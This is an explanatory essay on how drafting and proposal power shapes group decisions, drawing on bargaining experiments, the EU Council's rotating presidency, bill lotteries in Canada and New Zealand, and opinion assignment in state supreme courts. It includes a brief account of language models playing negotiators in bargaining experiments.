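In the one-round game, almost everyone who sought a single partner chose the weak one, who would get only 5 percent if the text failed. In the two-round game, the weak partner was the member who would get 90 percent if both texts failed, because the second drafter would leave her out. Almost two thirds of those seeking one partner at Irvine chose the wrong member, compared with 12 percent at Caltech. In the three-round game with an announced drafter, Irvine students did little better than chance, and a quarter of the Caltech choices were wrong.

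Voters also had trouble. In the one-round games, members in a strong position were much more likely to reject an offer, and inequality had no detectable effect on votes. In the three-round games at Irvine, a member's real bargaining strength made no difference to her vote, but the more unequal the proposal, the more likely she was to reject it.

A drafter who has no idea what others will accept does well to offer half, even if she is entirely selfish. Suppose she thinks her partner's minimum is equally likely to be anywhere from zero up to some limit of at least half the sum. The chance that an offer of x passes is then proportional to x, up to that limit. If she expects a share d after a rejection, a successful offer gains her 1 − x − d, so she should make

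x(1 − x − d)

as large as possible. The best offer is (1 − d)/2. If she expects nothing after a rejection, or doesn't think that far ahead, she offers half. If she expects 20 percent, she offers 40 and keeps 60.

The drafters did nearly as well as they could against these voters. In the three-round game at Irvine with a different, announced second drafter, the most profitable proposal gave the drafter 51 percent, and at Caltech it gave 53 percent. A drafter who followed the theory and tried to keep everything would usually have lost the vote.

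The comparison between short and long games is imperfect because the reversion in the shorter games is very unequal, which may make an unequal text seem more normal. Still, the mistakes in choosing partners are hard to explain unless players are somewhat confused about who is weak.

In the three-round games at Irvine with an announced drafter, about 40 percent of the agreements split the sum equally between two members and left the third with nothing or almost nothing. About as many split it equally among all three.

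### Unequal chances in the laboratory

In the earlier example with drafting chances of 36, 33 and 31 percent and at most two rounds, the member most likely to draft should end up with the least. Lee and Sethi tested this exact setup with 198 students in Amsterdam, who divided €60 in groups of three.

In practice, the member with the highest chance of becoming the drafter earned at least as much on average as the others, because drafters often chose her as their partner instead of avoiding her.

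In this version, a drafter loses little by choosing the wrong partner. If the member with a 36 percent chance buys the vote of the member with 33 percent instead of the one with 31, she loses only €1.20. Lee and Sethi therefore ran another version with second-round chances of 70, 26 and 4 percent, which makes the loss much larger. About 40 percent of the proposals that paid one partner still paid the wrong one, even in the last five games. Having the computer cast the votes according to theory didn't reduce these mistakes either.

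The predicted penalty appeared only in a separate version, in which players cast their own votes but, instead of a second round, the computer gave the whole sum to one member drawn at random. The member with the highest chance earned €20.20 on average, and the member with the middle chance earned €22.33. By the last five games, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

In the second half of the experiment, the students could pay up to €1 for a better chance of getting the role they wanted. Most paid something, and in every version over 70 percent of those who paid wanted the highest chance of drafting. Under the theory, they should have paid for the lowest chance in the basic game.

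Drafters in other experiments have also chosen partners badly. Diermeier and Morton (2005), in *Experiments in Majoritarian Bargaining*, found that the model predicted the drafter's choice of partner hardly better than a coin flip. This is reassuring for a group that wants to favor a weaker member by giving her more tickets in the lottery, because the perverse effect depends on drafters noticing small differences in bargaining strength, and most drafters don't notice them.

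### When anyone may propose at any time

Tremewan and Vanberg ran an experiment without a drafter, in Vienna with 105 participants. It is the closest laboratory case to parallel drafting. Three players saw a triangle of circles on a screen, each representing a division of the sum. Any player could click on a circle at any time, and everyone saw the choice immediately. The game ended when two players (or all three, under unanimity) stayed on the same circle for five seconds. The sum shrank by a tenth every ten seconds, and each reduction corresponds to a rejected proposal in the ordinary game.

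Tremewan and Vanberg define the proposer as the player who first clicked on the circle that the group eventually agreed on. Under majority rule, the proposer got the same as her best-paid partner in about 65 percent of the games, less in 23 percent and more in only 12 percent. In Miller and Vanberg's experiment, which had the same group size and cost of delay, the proposer usually got slightly more than her partners.

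Competition for a place in the majority probably explains the reversal. Suppose two players are about to agree on an even split. The third can stop them only by offering one of them more than half, so when her proposal wins, she gets less than half herself.

Under majority rule, the first player to click on anything still had an advantage, earning 36 percent of the original sum on average, compared with 30 percent for the others. An early proposal may attract a partner before the other two players pair up, even if it isn't the one that finally passes.

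But competition didn't protect the member who was left out. Under majority rule, someone got nothing in 72 percent of the games, and in 83 percent of the later ones. Three-way equal splits fell from 37 percent of agreements in the first game to 5 percent in the last. Letting everyone draft seems to remove the drafter's advantage without reducing what a majority can take from a minority.

Two features of the design limit the comparison. Players could divide the sum only in twelfths, so nobody could propose 60-40, the most common agreement in the earlier experiment. A player who wanted a small advantage had to ask for at least seven twelfths, or 58 percent. Players could also see and answer each other's proposals within seconds. People who write letters separately and submit them by a deadline can't do that, so they may compete less fiercely.

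### How often the first text fails

In Kim's majority-rule games, 87 percent of first texts passed, compared with 100 percent in theory. Under unanimity, 72 percent passed in groups of three and 63 percent in groups of seven, and about 4 percent of the groups of three never agreed and earned nothing. In the groups of seven, two stubborn players out of 56 accounted for 14 of the 44 failed first texts.

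Miller and Vanberg (2015), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, also found that proposals failed more often under unanimity and in larger groups. More people have to agree, many of them reject anything below an equal share, and drafters in large groups ask for more relative to that share.

Letting members propose at any time doesn't eliminate delay. In Tremewan and Vanberg's experiment, 25 percent of majority-rule games and 46 percent of unanimity games went past the first ten seconds. Delay cost the groups 4 percent of the sum under majority rule and 15 percent under unanimity. A group that requires unanimity to protect itself from its drafter therefore loses more to delay than it would under majority rule, even when no one has a monopoly on drafting.

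### From dividing money to writing a letter

Students in these experiments play for small amounts. Those in Kim's earned about $21 for a little over an hour, including $7 for showing up. Larger sums might make them think harder, but Agranov and colleagues describe an older experiment on two-person bargaining that raised the stakes and still got results far from the theory's predictions.

It probably matters more that the players are strangers who meet once, anonymously, and never have to face a neighbor they left with nothing. Experiments by Agranov and Tergiman suggest that when people deal with each other repeatedly, the standard theory may still predict some of the results if the drafter is drawn at random. It fails if the players' behavior affects who drafts. A residents' association that draws lots for its drafter is therefore closer to the laboratory than one whose secretary keeps her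 job as long as people are happy with her.

Evidence from real politics also suggests that drafters have a smaller advantage than the model predicts. In the model, the party that leads negotiations to form a government gets far more than its share of the ministries. According to studies cited in *Nominal bargaining power, selection protocol, and discounting in legislative bargaining* (Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli, 2005), ministries are divided more nearly in proportion to the votes each party contributes.

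None of the experiments asked participants to write prose, so applying their results to letters and statements requires inference. Money can be divided finely, and every player can see exactly what a proposal gives her. Someone drafting a letter has to guess how much a softened sentence is worth to another member of the group. By the reasoning of Agranov and colleagues, this uncertainty should make the drafter more generous.

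But the uncertainty also affects the voters, which may help the drafter. A player offered 10 tokens out of 150 knows it's a bad offer, while a neighbor may not notice that the third paragraph of a text commits the association to something she opposes. The experiments remove this source of drafting power completely, so their figures could be too low for written texts even if they are right for money.

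The experiments are more informative about behavior that doesn't depend on what is being divided. People resent a drafter who overreaches, misjudge who is in a weak position, and get better with practice at leaving someone out. There is little reason to think they do so only when bargaining over money.

### Skilled drafters and AI drafters

No experiment described here gave players an AI adviser, but the Irvine results allow a rough estimate of how much closer to the theory such advice, or better skills, might bring drafters. When first drafters had no information about the next drafter, they could expect about 35 percent of the sum from their typical proposals, after allowing for rejections. The best possible proposal would have raised that to 45 percent. When a different second drafter was announced, the figures were about 40 and 44 percent.

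A perfect adviser who helped only the drafter would therefore have gained her between 4 and 10 points in these two games, because the voters would have rejected any proposal that gave her more. She would still have been far below the 67 or 100 percent that theory predicts.

Advising the voters could make more difference. If each member had an assistant that correctly told her she would get nothing from the next drafter, she might accept much less from this one. Announcing the next drafter could then become as harmful as Ali and colleagues predict. The higher shares at Caltech, where voters better understood their own strength, fit this idea. But an assistant might also advise her to refuse and make a deal with the other members, and these experiments don't show which advice people would follow.

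Tests with AI players are still rare, and many involve only two parties. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), for example, has nine language models conduct 2,160 negotiations and varies who proposes first. With two parties, a proposer can't form a majority by leaving someone out.

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Fuad Ali (2026) had one language model play all three representatives in each negotiation, each instructed to get as much as possible for its own group. One representative picked a plan from a fixed list, and all three voted on it. If the plan failed, each group got a fallback payoff.

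When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played all the roles, majority rule produced the pattern familiar from theory. In games where the groups' interests conflicted, 15 of 24 proposals passed, and all 15 left one group worse off than the fallback would have. Under unanimity, only 2 of 24 passed, and both benefited everyone.

The AI drafters were poor strategists when they needed every vote. In 60 further games under unanimity, with the model Qwen3-Next-80B, two of the four available plans would have made all three groups better off. The representative who stood to lose from the drafter's favorite plan always asked for one of these two, but the drafter proposed either of them in only 6 games. In one game, one of these plans would have given the drafter 57 points. It instead proposed a plan that would have given it 77 but left another group 9 points worse off. That group's representative voted no, and the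 drafter ended up with 41.

When Fuad Ali showed the drafter how many groups would gain from each plan, it proposed one that benefited all three groups in 31 of 60 games. This was a large improvement, but picking plans at random would have done about as well. The voters were more reliable. In this experiment and a similar earlier one, they approved every proposal that benefited all three groups, and the losing group's representative rejected every proposal that didn't.

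These models were much weaker than the best ones available by late 2026, and stronger drafters might avoid such mistakes. The drafter also had only one chance and no successor, so the games don't test whether AI players would exploit a published rota or punish a drafter who failed.

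## The rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union

The Council of the European Union is the body in which ministers from the 27 member governments negotiate and adopt EU laws. The governments take turns chairing it, a role called the presidency. Each turn lasts six months, compared with minutes for a drafter in a laboratory game, and each government gets one every thirteen and a half years. Ireland holds the presidency in the second half of 2026, and Lithuania takes over in January 2027.

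The European Commission, the EU's executive, makes the first proposal for a law, and most laws also need the agreement of the European Parliament. But once a proposal reaches the Council, the chair keeps and updates the single text that the governments negotiate on, and writes compromise proposals to get it passed. According to Häge (2019), in *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, the chair also meets governments one at a time, in private talks nicknamed "confessionals," to learn what each could accept. The government holding the chair probably knows more than any other about which texts could pass.

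The chair does this by custom and has few formal rights. Any government may propose amendments, and a simple majority can overrule the chair on procedure, so the Council's procedure is closer to an open rule than to an up-or-down vote. The chair's text still has an advantage because it comes first, and anyone who wants a different text has to write it and prolong the talks.

### Power over the text and power over the timetable

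A chair can also influence the result without changing the text, by deciding what the Council discusses, when, and for how long. Häge (2017), in *The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency*, calls this scheduling power and distinguishes it from proposal-making power, the chair's influence over what a law contains.

The Council's working parties, the groups of national officials who settle most of the details, ask for more meeting rooms and interpreters than the Council has. One official from the chair's delegation decides which working parties get them, partly according to the chair's priorities.

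The other governments accept that a chair will favour its political priorities in the timetable. The Council's handbook allows this but requires the chair to be neutral about content. A biased timetable does limited damage, because a chair can hold up a law for six months at most, and governments work harder on projects they care about. Bias in the text can last much longer, because the text can become law and remain in force.

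Häge measured how much the timetable depends on who is in the chair, using the dates and lengths of working-party meetings in 17 policy areas from 1995 to 2014. After removing long-term trends, he calculated how much of the monthly variation in each area's share of meeting time was associated with changes of chair. The figure was 37 percent for research, 28 or 29 percent for telecommunications, development and fisheries, and zero for the environment, where a single working party handles all domestic issues and meets every week by convention.

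These figures may overstate the chair's influence, because an outside event that happens to last about six months can look like a change of priorities. Häge treats the exercise as a test the theory could have failed, but doesn't consider passing it strong proof.

The presidency can use its control of the timetable to control the text. Jonas Tallberg, a political scientist whose case studies Häge reviews, gives the example of a law on scrapped cars that the governments had informally agreed on before Germany took the chair in January 1999. Germany delayed the formal adoption until the end of its term and used the time to gather enough allies to block the deal.

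### Who gains when a law passes

Three studies of the chair's power over the text use the same data, from a project that interviewed experts about 66 Commission proposals from 1999–2001. For each disputed issue, the experts placed each of the 15 member governments, the Commission and the Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100. The data also include the final result and what would have applied without a new law.

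Schalk, Torenvlied and colleagues (2007), in *The Power of the Presidency in EU Council Decision-making*, used as a baseline the average of the governments' positions, weighted by voting power and by how much each government cared about the issue. They found that the chair pulled results away from this average towards its own position, but only in the final stages of a negotiation. Thomson (2008), in *The council presidency in the European Union*, measured how far each government's position was from the result, allowing for how extreme that position was. He also found that the government in the chair when a law was adopted had an advantage, though it was significant only at the 10 percent level.

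Warntjen (2008), in *The Council Presidency*, objected to comparing distances across issues. In the negotiations on an education program, one scale ran from no money to €2.5 billion, and another ran from the phrase "European Dimension of Education" to "European Education Area." A shift of 50 points doesn't mean the same thing on both. For each issue, he therefore asked only whether a government did better than one would expect if the chair had no special power.

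Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so he predicted it in two ways, first by assuming hard bargaining. Suppose the five members of the playground example are governments with one vote each, a new law needs four votes, and the existing law stands at 10. The governments at 40, 50, 70 and 90 can pass a new law together. Of these four, the government at 40 has the least to gain, so it can hold out for exactly what it wants, and the prediction is 40.

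The second prediction assumes that everyone badly wants an agreement and is willing to compromise. It is the same kind of weighted average that Schalk and colleagues used. With equal weights, it comes to 54.

If the actual result is 60 and the member at 90 held the presidency, she did better than either prediction. The member at 70 also did better, but only by luck, because that member had no special power. Warntjen therefore compared how often governments did better than predicted when they held the presidency and when they didn't. He also allowed for whether the Commission or the Parliament happened to be on a government's side.

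His estimates for an otherwise average government are as follows. "In the chair" here means in the chair when the law was signed.

| Prediction | Commission's support | Beat it when not in the chair | Beat it when in the chair | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bargaining | No | 14.5% | 30.8% | 16.3 points |
| Hard bargaining | Yes | 32.4% | 55.7% | 23.3 points |
| Compromise | No | 28.2% | 43.7% | 15.5 points |
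| Compromise | Yes | 49.9% | 66.3% | 16.4 points |

Being in the chair at the end helped a government nearly as much as having the Commission's support, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. Warntjen's coefficients imply that the chair multiplied a government's odds of beating the hard-bargaining prediction by 2.6 (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 5.0) and its odds of beating the compromise prediction by 2.0 (1.1 to 3.6). Only one government was in the chair at the end of each issue, so the 94 issues gave him at most 94 such cases.

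If the presidency does give a government an advantage, rotation shares that advantage out without reducing it. In a Council of 15, each government would have it on about one law in fifteen, and another government would have it on each of the rest. That may be fair over a whole cycle, but a law can last for decades, and the government holding the presidency when it passes gets the benefit.

### Influence, concessions or timing

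Some scholars expect governments to get less of what they want while they hold the presidency. Other governments judge the chair by how many deals it closes and whether it behaves neutrally, so it may give up its own demands to get an agreement. In 2007, for example, Germany set aside its accommodating policy towards Russia and worked for a common position that more critical eastern members could support. *The Presidency Effect* examines why governments change their stance while they hold the presidency, even though no rule requires them to. If the chair started out in the minority, its change of stance can decide the result.

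Warntjen's figures count against this as a general rule, because governments that made unusual concessions should have beaten the predictions less often. But concessions could also have produced his result by accident. Häge warns that the experts may not always have distinguished the position a government took as chair from the one it privately preferred. If a chair had already moved towards the likely compromise, the final text would be close to its recorded position. All three studies would share this error, so their agreement doesn't rule it out.

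A more serious problem is that the chair influences when the Council decides. Suppose a government in the chair has no influence over any text but brings to a vote only the laws that are turning out the way it wants, and leaves the rest to its successor. It will then like every law adopted during its term. Häge raises this objection to all the studies based on the 66 proposals, drawing on work by the political scientist Mareike Kleine.

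Some of Warntjen's own results support this. He found no reliable advantage for the government that held the presidency when the Commission made its proposal, or for the one that held it when the Council first reached political agreement. If the advantage came from writing the text, the government holding the presidency at the political agreement should have had it too.

The pattern is even odder for laws on which the Council only had to consult the Parliament. The Council may formally adopt these laws some time after the political agreement, sometimes with only points of language left to clarify. Yet the government holding the presidency at formal adoption still had the advantage, while the one holding it at the political agreement seemed, if anything, to do worse. Warntjen suggests that presidencies may benefit from private information and time pressure near the end, or may influence the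 timing of decisions more than their content.

Studies of spending are harder to dismiss on these grounds, since it is difficult to delay a budget until a friendlier government holds the chair. Häge cites Aksoy (2010), who found that governments in the chair during budget negotiations received a larger share of EU transfers. Carnegie and Marinov (2017) found that governments in the chair steered more development aid to their former colonies. Häge finds these results puzzling, because everyone can see who gets the money and could overrule the chair. They do fit one part of the theory, that a drafter has more freedom when dividing money than when choosing a point on a scale.

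Most case studies find that chairs have little influence over content. The exceptions Tallberg identifies involve large countries, such as France, which in 2000 presented "compromises" on the Treaty of Nice that matched its own position. It is hard to know how much of that influence came from holding the chair and how much from France's power as a large country.

### Waiting out a chair

As Warntjen notes, a government that dislikes the chair's text can wait for the next chair, whose views may be closer to its own, rather than accept the text or write a better one. It can plan for this because the EU published the order of turns through 2030 in 2016. In the playground example, announcing that the median member would draft next took away all the current drafter's power.

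Most laws take long enough to negotiate that several presidencies chair the talks. Van Gruisen (2019), in *The Trio Presidency and the Efficiency of Council Decision-Making*, puts the average time to a first agreement in the Council at about 15 months, and a negotiation of that length has three or four chairs. One set of disputed proposals on health and safety at work had twelve. The chairs that moved the proposals forward were mostly governments with high standards at home, which scheduled more meetings on them than governments with low standards did.

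Portugal and Britain, which chaired the Council in succession in 1992, were both in the minority on the EU's working time directive, adopted in 1993. According to Kleine's account, chairs in the minority either shelved the directive or made no progress because the other governments rejected their proposals. Britain, which had serious objections, stalled. The delay lasted some months, but the majority didn't have to accept a British text. Häge points out that other governments may even prefer a pause to negotiating under a chair they don't trust.

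A 2021 study by van Gruisen and Christophe Crombez found that the Commission tends to introduce proposals when its priorities are close to those of the presidency. Publishing the order of presidencies therefore gives the Commission, which never holds the presidency, some power over timing.

Waiting for a friendlier chair works best when the existing rules are tolerable. It is much less useful when money runs out on a fixed date or when none of the next few chairs is friendlier.

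In theory, a drafter dividing money by majority vote can take everything if members know who drafts next and the drafter can leave that successor out of the majority. The Council publishes the order of its presidencies, but the chair can seldom leave out its successor, because governments usually look for a text that nearly everyone can accept. They do this even when the formal rule is a qualified majority, as it was for most of the 66 proposals, when it meant 62 of 87 weighted votes.

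Kleine explains this as a kind of insurance. If a government faces serious pressure at home, the others accommodate it, because they may need the same favor later. She argues that the chair's main job is to decide whether the pressure is real. The others will trust its judgment only if it has nothing to gain from the concession, so a chair that wants something for itself loses much of its authority over that text.

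This makes the Council a poor guide for groups that decide by bare majority. A residents' association that copied the Council's published rotation, but not its practice of deciding by near-consensus or the right to amend, would leave out much of what restrains the chair.

### After the Lisbon Treaty

The Lisbon Treaty, which took effect in December 2009, took some of the most important meetings away from the rotating chair but left it in charge of most lawmaking. Vaznonytė (2022) reports in *Entrepreneurs of Compromise* that the agendas of chairs since then have differed by about 30 percent in the weight they give to policy issues, with the rest inherited. The weight given to foreign affairs and the economy stays fairly stable, while the weight given to topics such as regional policy and civil rights varies with the chair. In her doctoral thesis, *Many Policies, Little Time*, Vaznonytė coded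 the programs of 40 chairs from 1997 to 2017 and concluded that the chair has kept some influence over both the agenda and the laws.

The chair's best opportunity to shape a text may now lie outside the Council's own meetings, in trilogues, which are informal talks where the chair represents all the governments before the Parliament and the Commission. About 75 percent of legislation involved a trilogue in 2016, up from less than 10 percent in 2005. The chair can present the resulting text to the governments as a hard-won deal. They may still reject it, but changing it would mean reopening talks with the Parliament, so their choice is close to a yes-or-no vote.

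A chair could also misrepresent what the Parliament would accept. The main safeguard is the Commission, which attends both the negotiations with the Parliament and the Council's meetings, and so can expose a chair that does this.

Voting records show little about how chairs use this position. Poliscidata's *EU Council Voting Shifts Not Due to Individual Presidency* summarizes a study of votes on 1,038 laws between 2007 and 2014. Since 2007, governments have taken their turns in teams of three, and members of the current team were more likely to vote yes. Holding the chair had no significant further effect. As Häge points out, a chair may vote yes because it shaped the text, because it gave way, or because it never put unwelcome texts to a vote.

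The estimates of the chair's effect on content therefore still come mainly from a Council of 15 members. One later study that Häge cites suggests the effect may have weakened after the EU grew to 25 members in 2004.

### Repairs to the rotation

Frequent changes of chair can also disrupt the Council's work. A chair may be close to a deal when its term ends, and its successor may have other priorities. In 2001 Javier Solana, then the Council's secretary-general, complained that each chair was tempted to impose its own priorities on the EU. The governments have been trying to fix this problem for half a century.

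The simplest fix would have been longer turns. In a 1975 report on the future of the Community, the Belgian prime minister, Leo Tindemans, proposed extending them from six months to a year, but the governments kept the six-month turn. The change would have doubled the wait between a government's turns from four and a half years to nine, since the Community then had nine members. With today's 27 members, the wait would be 27 years.

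In 1979 a committee known as the Three Wise Men described a "virtual breakdown in Council work" under some particularly bad chairs. They wanted the chair to have clearly defined duties, more staff, and the authority to keep discipline in meetings. These changes might have helped a weak chair, but they would also have given a determined one more power.

In 1981 the governments began to link successive turns. In foreign affairs, the previous and next chairs supported the current one, an arrangement called the troika that lasted until 1999. In 2002 the governments introduced three-year programs and allowed the next chair to take over a working party early if most of the work would fall in its term. Since January 2007, teams of three governments have had to agree on a joint 18-month program, although each still chairs for six months. The EU mixes large and small, old and new members in each team.

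Van Gruisen tested whether the teams made the Council faster, using 1,927 proposals from 2000 to 2012. At any given moment, a pending proposal was 51 percent more likely to reach a first agreement if the Commission had introduced it under the team system, or 38 percent in the version of the analysis with the most controls. Wider disagreement among governments slowed decisions before 2007, but not under the teams. He thinks three governments with different views settle some disputes among themselves while preparing the program.

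A second test was less conclusive. He compared monthly averages for the 30 months before and after the change and found that the time to agreement fell by about 16 percent. That drop was significant only at the 10 percent level, and an alternative method found no significant drop. He also had no comparison group without teams. In the same month, Germany took the chair and Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU, though two more members would be more likely to slow decisions than speed them up.

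Vaznonytė is less impressed by the joint programs. They tend to be broad because each government adds its own priorities, and they are often out of date by the end of the 18 months. Both accounts can be right if the teams help mainly by making three governments talk to each other early, whatever they write in the program.

The Lisbon Treaty went further and ended rotation in two bodies. The European Council, where heads of state and government set the EU's direction, now elects a president for two and a half years, renewable once. The EU's High Representative, who is also a vice-president of the Commission, chairs the meetings of foreign ministers. According to Häge, rotation ended there because these bodies deal with long-running matters, which suffer most from a change of chair every six months. While governments were settling these reforms, Clingendael's *Reforming the EU Presidency?*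 (2008) judged that the reforms rested on too little empirical evidence.

The two permanent posts provide more continuity than rotation did, but less of the protection that comes from taking turns. A president who serves both terms runs the European Council's agenda for five years, long enough for ten governments to have had a turn under the old system. A government that disagrees with the president can't wait for a new chair in January or July, as it still can in most meetings of the Council of the European Union.

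## Bill lotteries and courts that assign the opinion writer by rotation or lot

A government chairing the Council of the European Union can speed up the laws it likes and delay the others, so it is hard to tell how much it gains from writing the text. Parliaments that draw lots for the right to propose a bill allow a cleaner comparison. Elsewhere, the members who propose the most bills may also be the most ambitious or hardworking, and might win more votes even without proposing any. When a draw decides, winners and losers are alike on average, so any later difference too large to be chance comes from winning the draw.

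This comparison shows what a member gains from getting a turn, but not what would change if party leaders handed out the turns, because every member compared belongs to a parliament that uses a lottery.

### The draws in Canada and New Zealand

In both countries the government writes most laws, and parliament sets aside a little time for bills from other members. Since 2004, Canada's House of Commons has drawn the names of all eligible members at the start of each parliament. Ministers and their parliamentary secretaries can't take part. Members may propose a bill or a motion in the order of the draw, and the parliament always ends before everyone has had a turn. Over the first six parliaments, members drew a place early enough to get a turn 599 times and missed out 667 times. Nearly all the members who got a turn used it.

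Canada's lottery therefore produces a published order of members. In theory, a published order would be dangerous if the members were dividing money, but it matters less here because each member brings a different bill. If the House rejects one member's bill, the next member in line doesn't get to rewrite it.

New Zealand instead holds a new draw whenever a place opens on Parliament's agenda, which has room for eight members' bills awaiting their first debate. *Legislative Activity and Private Benefits* (Morelli, Osnabrügge and Vannoni, 2018) describes the procedure. When the House finishes one of these debates, a politically neutral person draws a numbered token from a metal tin to select the next bill. A member may enter only one bill at a time, and since 2011 has had to submit a complete draft. Bills that are not drawn stay in for the next draw.

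The requirement for a complete draft also helps researchers. If entrants could wait until they won to write a bill, some winners might never produce one, and those who did might be the more diligent ones. In the period Morelli and colleagues studied, every winner proposed a bill.

### What winners gain

Loewen and Koop (2014), in *The ability to propose legislation leads to an increased vote share*, describe the first study of the Canadian lottery, which they carried out with Jaime Settle and James Fowler. They compared 165 winners with 239 losers from the parliaments of 2004 and 2006. Winners from the governing party got 5.3 percentage points more of the vote at the next election than losers from the same party, but opposition winners had no advantage over opposition losers.

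When Loewen and his coauthors adjusted for other differences between members, such as their previous share of the vote, the estimate fell from 5.3 points to 2.7. It was still statistically distinguishable from zero, but the drop was a reason for caution. In a large lottery, winners and losers would have been so similar that the adjustment would hardly have changed the estimate. But there were few governing-party winners in the two parliaments studied, and they happened to differ from the losers in other ways.

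The effect did not hold up when Sevi and Green extended the comparison to four more parliaments. In *Legislative reciprocity* (2025), they cite that earlier work and call the lottery's electoral effects muted. Across all six parliaments, the estimated gain from winning was about 0.6 points for the average member (95 percent confidence interval −0.4 to 1.6) and less than a tenth of a point for members of the governing party. Governing-party winners had gained more than opposition winners in both of the original parliaments, but they gained less in all four of the later ones.

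A small benefit remains possible, since the top of that interval, 1.6 points, would have changed the result in about 5 percent of the races. Canadians vote mainly for parties, so it isn't surprising that one bill does little for the member who proposed it. Morelli and colleagues cite similar results from New Zealand, where Williams and Indridason found no link between proposing a bill and a constituency member's share of the vote, but did find weak evidence that proposers moved up their party's list of candidates.

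Morelli and colleagues also tested whether winning the draw brought members gifts or payments. New Zealand's members must declare gifts worth more than NZ$500, such as trips and hospitality, and payments for activities such as speaking or consulting. About 28 percent of the entries in a draw came from members who declared a gift or payment that year. Winning raised the probability of declaring one by about 7 percentage points, though in the simplest version of the analysis the effect was significant only at the 10 percent level.

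The members whose bills became law seem to account for most of this. They were about 33 percentage points more likely to declare a gift or payment than winners whose bills failed, who were no more likely to declare one than members who lost the draw. Morelli and colleagues think that companies and associations reward members who look likely to be influential later. But the lottery decides only who gets to propose a bill. Whether the bill passes depends on its content and on the member's allies, who may also bring her invitations and speaking fees. The 33-point difference is therefore a correlation, based on only 16 successful bills.

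The main analysis also counts everything a member received in the calendar year of the draw, so a trip in February counts even if she won in October. When Morelli and colleagues instead used the following year's declarations for draws in the second half of the year, members with successful bills still received more.

### How many of the bills become law

Between 2009 and 2016, New Zealand's parliament held 47 draws. Members entered 679 different bills, many of them again and again:

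| Stage | Number of bills | Share of all bills entered |
|---|---|---|
| Entered at least once | 679 | 100% |
| Won a draw | 117 | 17% |
| Became law | 16 | 2.4% |

Labour, the Greens and two smaller opposition parties won 83 of the 117 places in the draws, while the governing National Party won 27. The right to draft did not by itself let the opposition write a good part of the country's law in those years, because most members' bills fail at their first debate and the government can veto any bill with a substantial effect on the budget.

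That veto mostly rules out bills that divide money, the kind of text that gives a drafter the most power. Canada's cabinet has a similar attitude, according to an article in the magazine Policy Options that calls any costly proposal from an ordinary member a non-starter.

The Canadian draw gives every eligible member the same chance, but winners from the governing party get more of their proposals adopted. The House adopted 63 percent of proposals from governing-party members and 23 percent of those from the opposition. Governing-party members may also choose safer subjects, so their party's extra votes may not explain the whole gap. These figures include motions, which may only call on the government to do something. Few of the bills become law. Time is also limited, and Policy Options notes that an unlucky member can go through a session of several years without a chance to move a bill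 forward.

There are exceptions. In 2007, the House passed an opposition member's bill requiring the Conservative government to meet the Kyoto Protocol's climate targets, which the government had said it would not do. Another member's bill made the national anthem's words gender-neutral. A bill can also have an effect without passing. Svend Robinson's 2001 bill to legalize same-sex marriage failed, but it drew attention to a question that many politicians preferred to ignore, and same-sex marriage became legal four years later.

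A lottery winner might trade favors to improve her chances. In Canada, members can formally add their names to a colleague's bill as seconders, and Sevi and Green tested whether members with good lottery numbers did this more often, in the hope of getting support in return. They found only a weak relationship. Members do support each other's bills, but mostly, it seems, because they already agree. The estimates are uncertain, though, and private promises of votes would not appear in the list of seconders.

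None of this measures how far a winner moved the law towards her own wishes. A lottery could in principle help measure that, since chance decides whose text parliament considers. But researchers would need to place each winner's views, the old law and the new law on the same scale, and 16 new laws on unrelated subjects are too few for a reliable answer.

### How courts choose the writer

In an appeals court with several judges, the majority decides who wins, and one judge usually writes the opinion explaining why. Lower courts follow that reasoning in later cases, so the wording can matter more than the result.

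At the US Supreme Court, the chief justice chooses who writes the opinion if he is in the majority, and otherwise the most senior justice in the majority does. Wahlbeck, in *Strategy and Constraints on Supreme Court Opinion Assignment*, describes this as a way of setting the agenda, because the choice of writer determines which version of the law the court sees in draft. A chair who appoints the drafters has the same kind of power.

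Most state supreme courts don't let anyone choose who writes the opinion. *Opinion Assignment Procedures and Conference Practices in State Supreme Courts* (Hall 1990) surveyed all 50 by telephone and found a strong preference for rotation or random assignment. The University of Georgia's later *Bias found in state supreme courts, according to UGA study* counts 22 states that rotate the job, 13 that assign it at random and 15 that leave it to someone's discretion.

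A judge who is assigned an opinion before the case is decided may end up in dissent. This can happen in Texas, where the justices reportedly draw their assignments before they hear the case, according to SCOTXblog's *New stats feature*. It can also happen in Nebraska, which rotates the job. News From The States describes two solutions there. The court can issue the opinion unsigned, and the outvoted judge can still write a separate dissent. Or she can ask the chief to give the opinion to someone else, who may keep some of her ideas. The second solution lets the chief choose the writer in a divided case, where the choice is likely to matter most.

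### Who gets to write

The University of Georgia's list comes from research by Robert Christensen, John Szmer and Justin Stritch, who examined decisions by all 50 courts from 1995 to 1998. In courts where someone chose the writer, Black male judges were 4 percent less likely than white male judges to be assigned the opinion in an average case. Under random assignment, the gap was 2 percent for the average case but 43 percent for high-profile cases. White women were also assigned fewer opinions than white men under random assignment. The researchers found no evidence of racial or gender bias in states that assigned opinions by rotation.

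An honest draw should favor no one except by luck. Christensen's explanation is that rotation is easy to monitor because everyone can see whose turn it is, while a judge who keeps missing out under a supposedly random rule can't easily tell whether she has been unlucky or someone has passed her over. The internet engineers' public draw removes this weakness.

A court could also produce such gaps without cheating. If judges who draw a case and then dissent must give it up, those who dissent more often will write fewer majority opinions, particularly in contentious cases. The comparison also included few Black judges, only seven of the 108 justices in 14 of the 15 states where someone chooses the writer. And the states chose their own rules, so the courts that rotate the job may differ from the others in ways unrelated to assignment.

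### How much the writer matters

Changing who writes the opinion changes the law only if the writer has some control over the opinion's content. McConkie (1976), in *Decision-Making in State Supreme Courts*, suggested that differences in procedure, including how courts assign opinions, did not affect the substance of their decisions. But that conclusion came from a questionnaire, and judges may not notice or admit that the choice of writer affects the law.

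Political scientists disagree about who controls an opinion. It might be the writer, since replacing her draft takes work, or the court's median judge, since no majority can form without her if positions lie on a single scale. *Who Controls the Content of Supreme Court Opinions?* (Carrubba, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) argues that it is the median of the judges in the majority, partly because a court has to decide an actual dispute as well as state a rule. Judges who favor the losing party cannot join the opinion even if they like its rule, so the writer has to satisfy the judges who want the same party to win.

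Suppose the five members in the playground example are judges, and those at 50, 70 and 90 outvote the other two. The chief, who is at 90, would pick herself to write the opinion.

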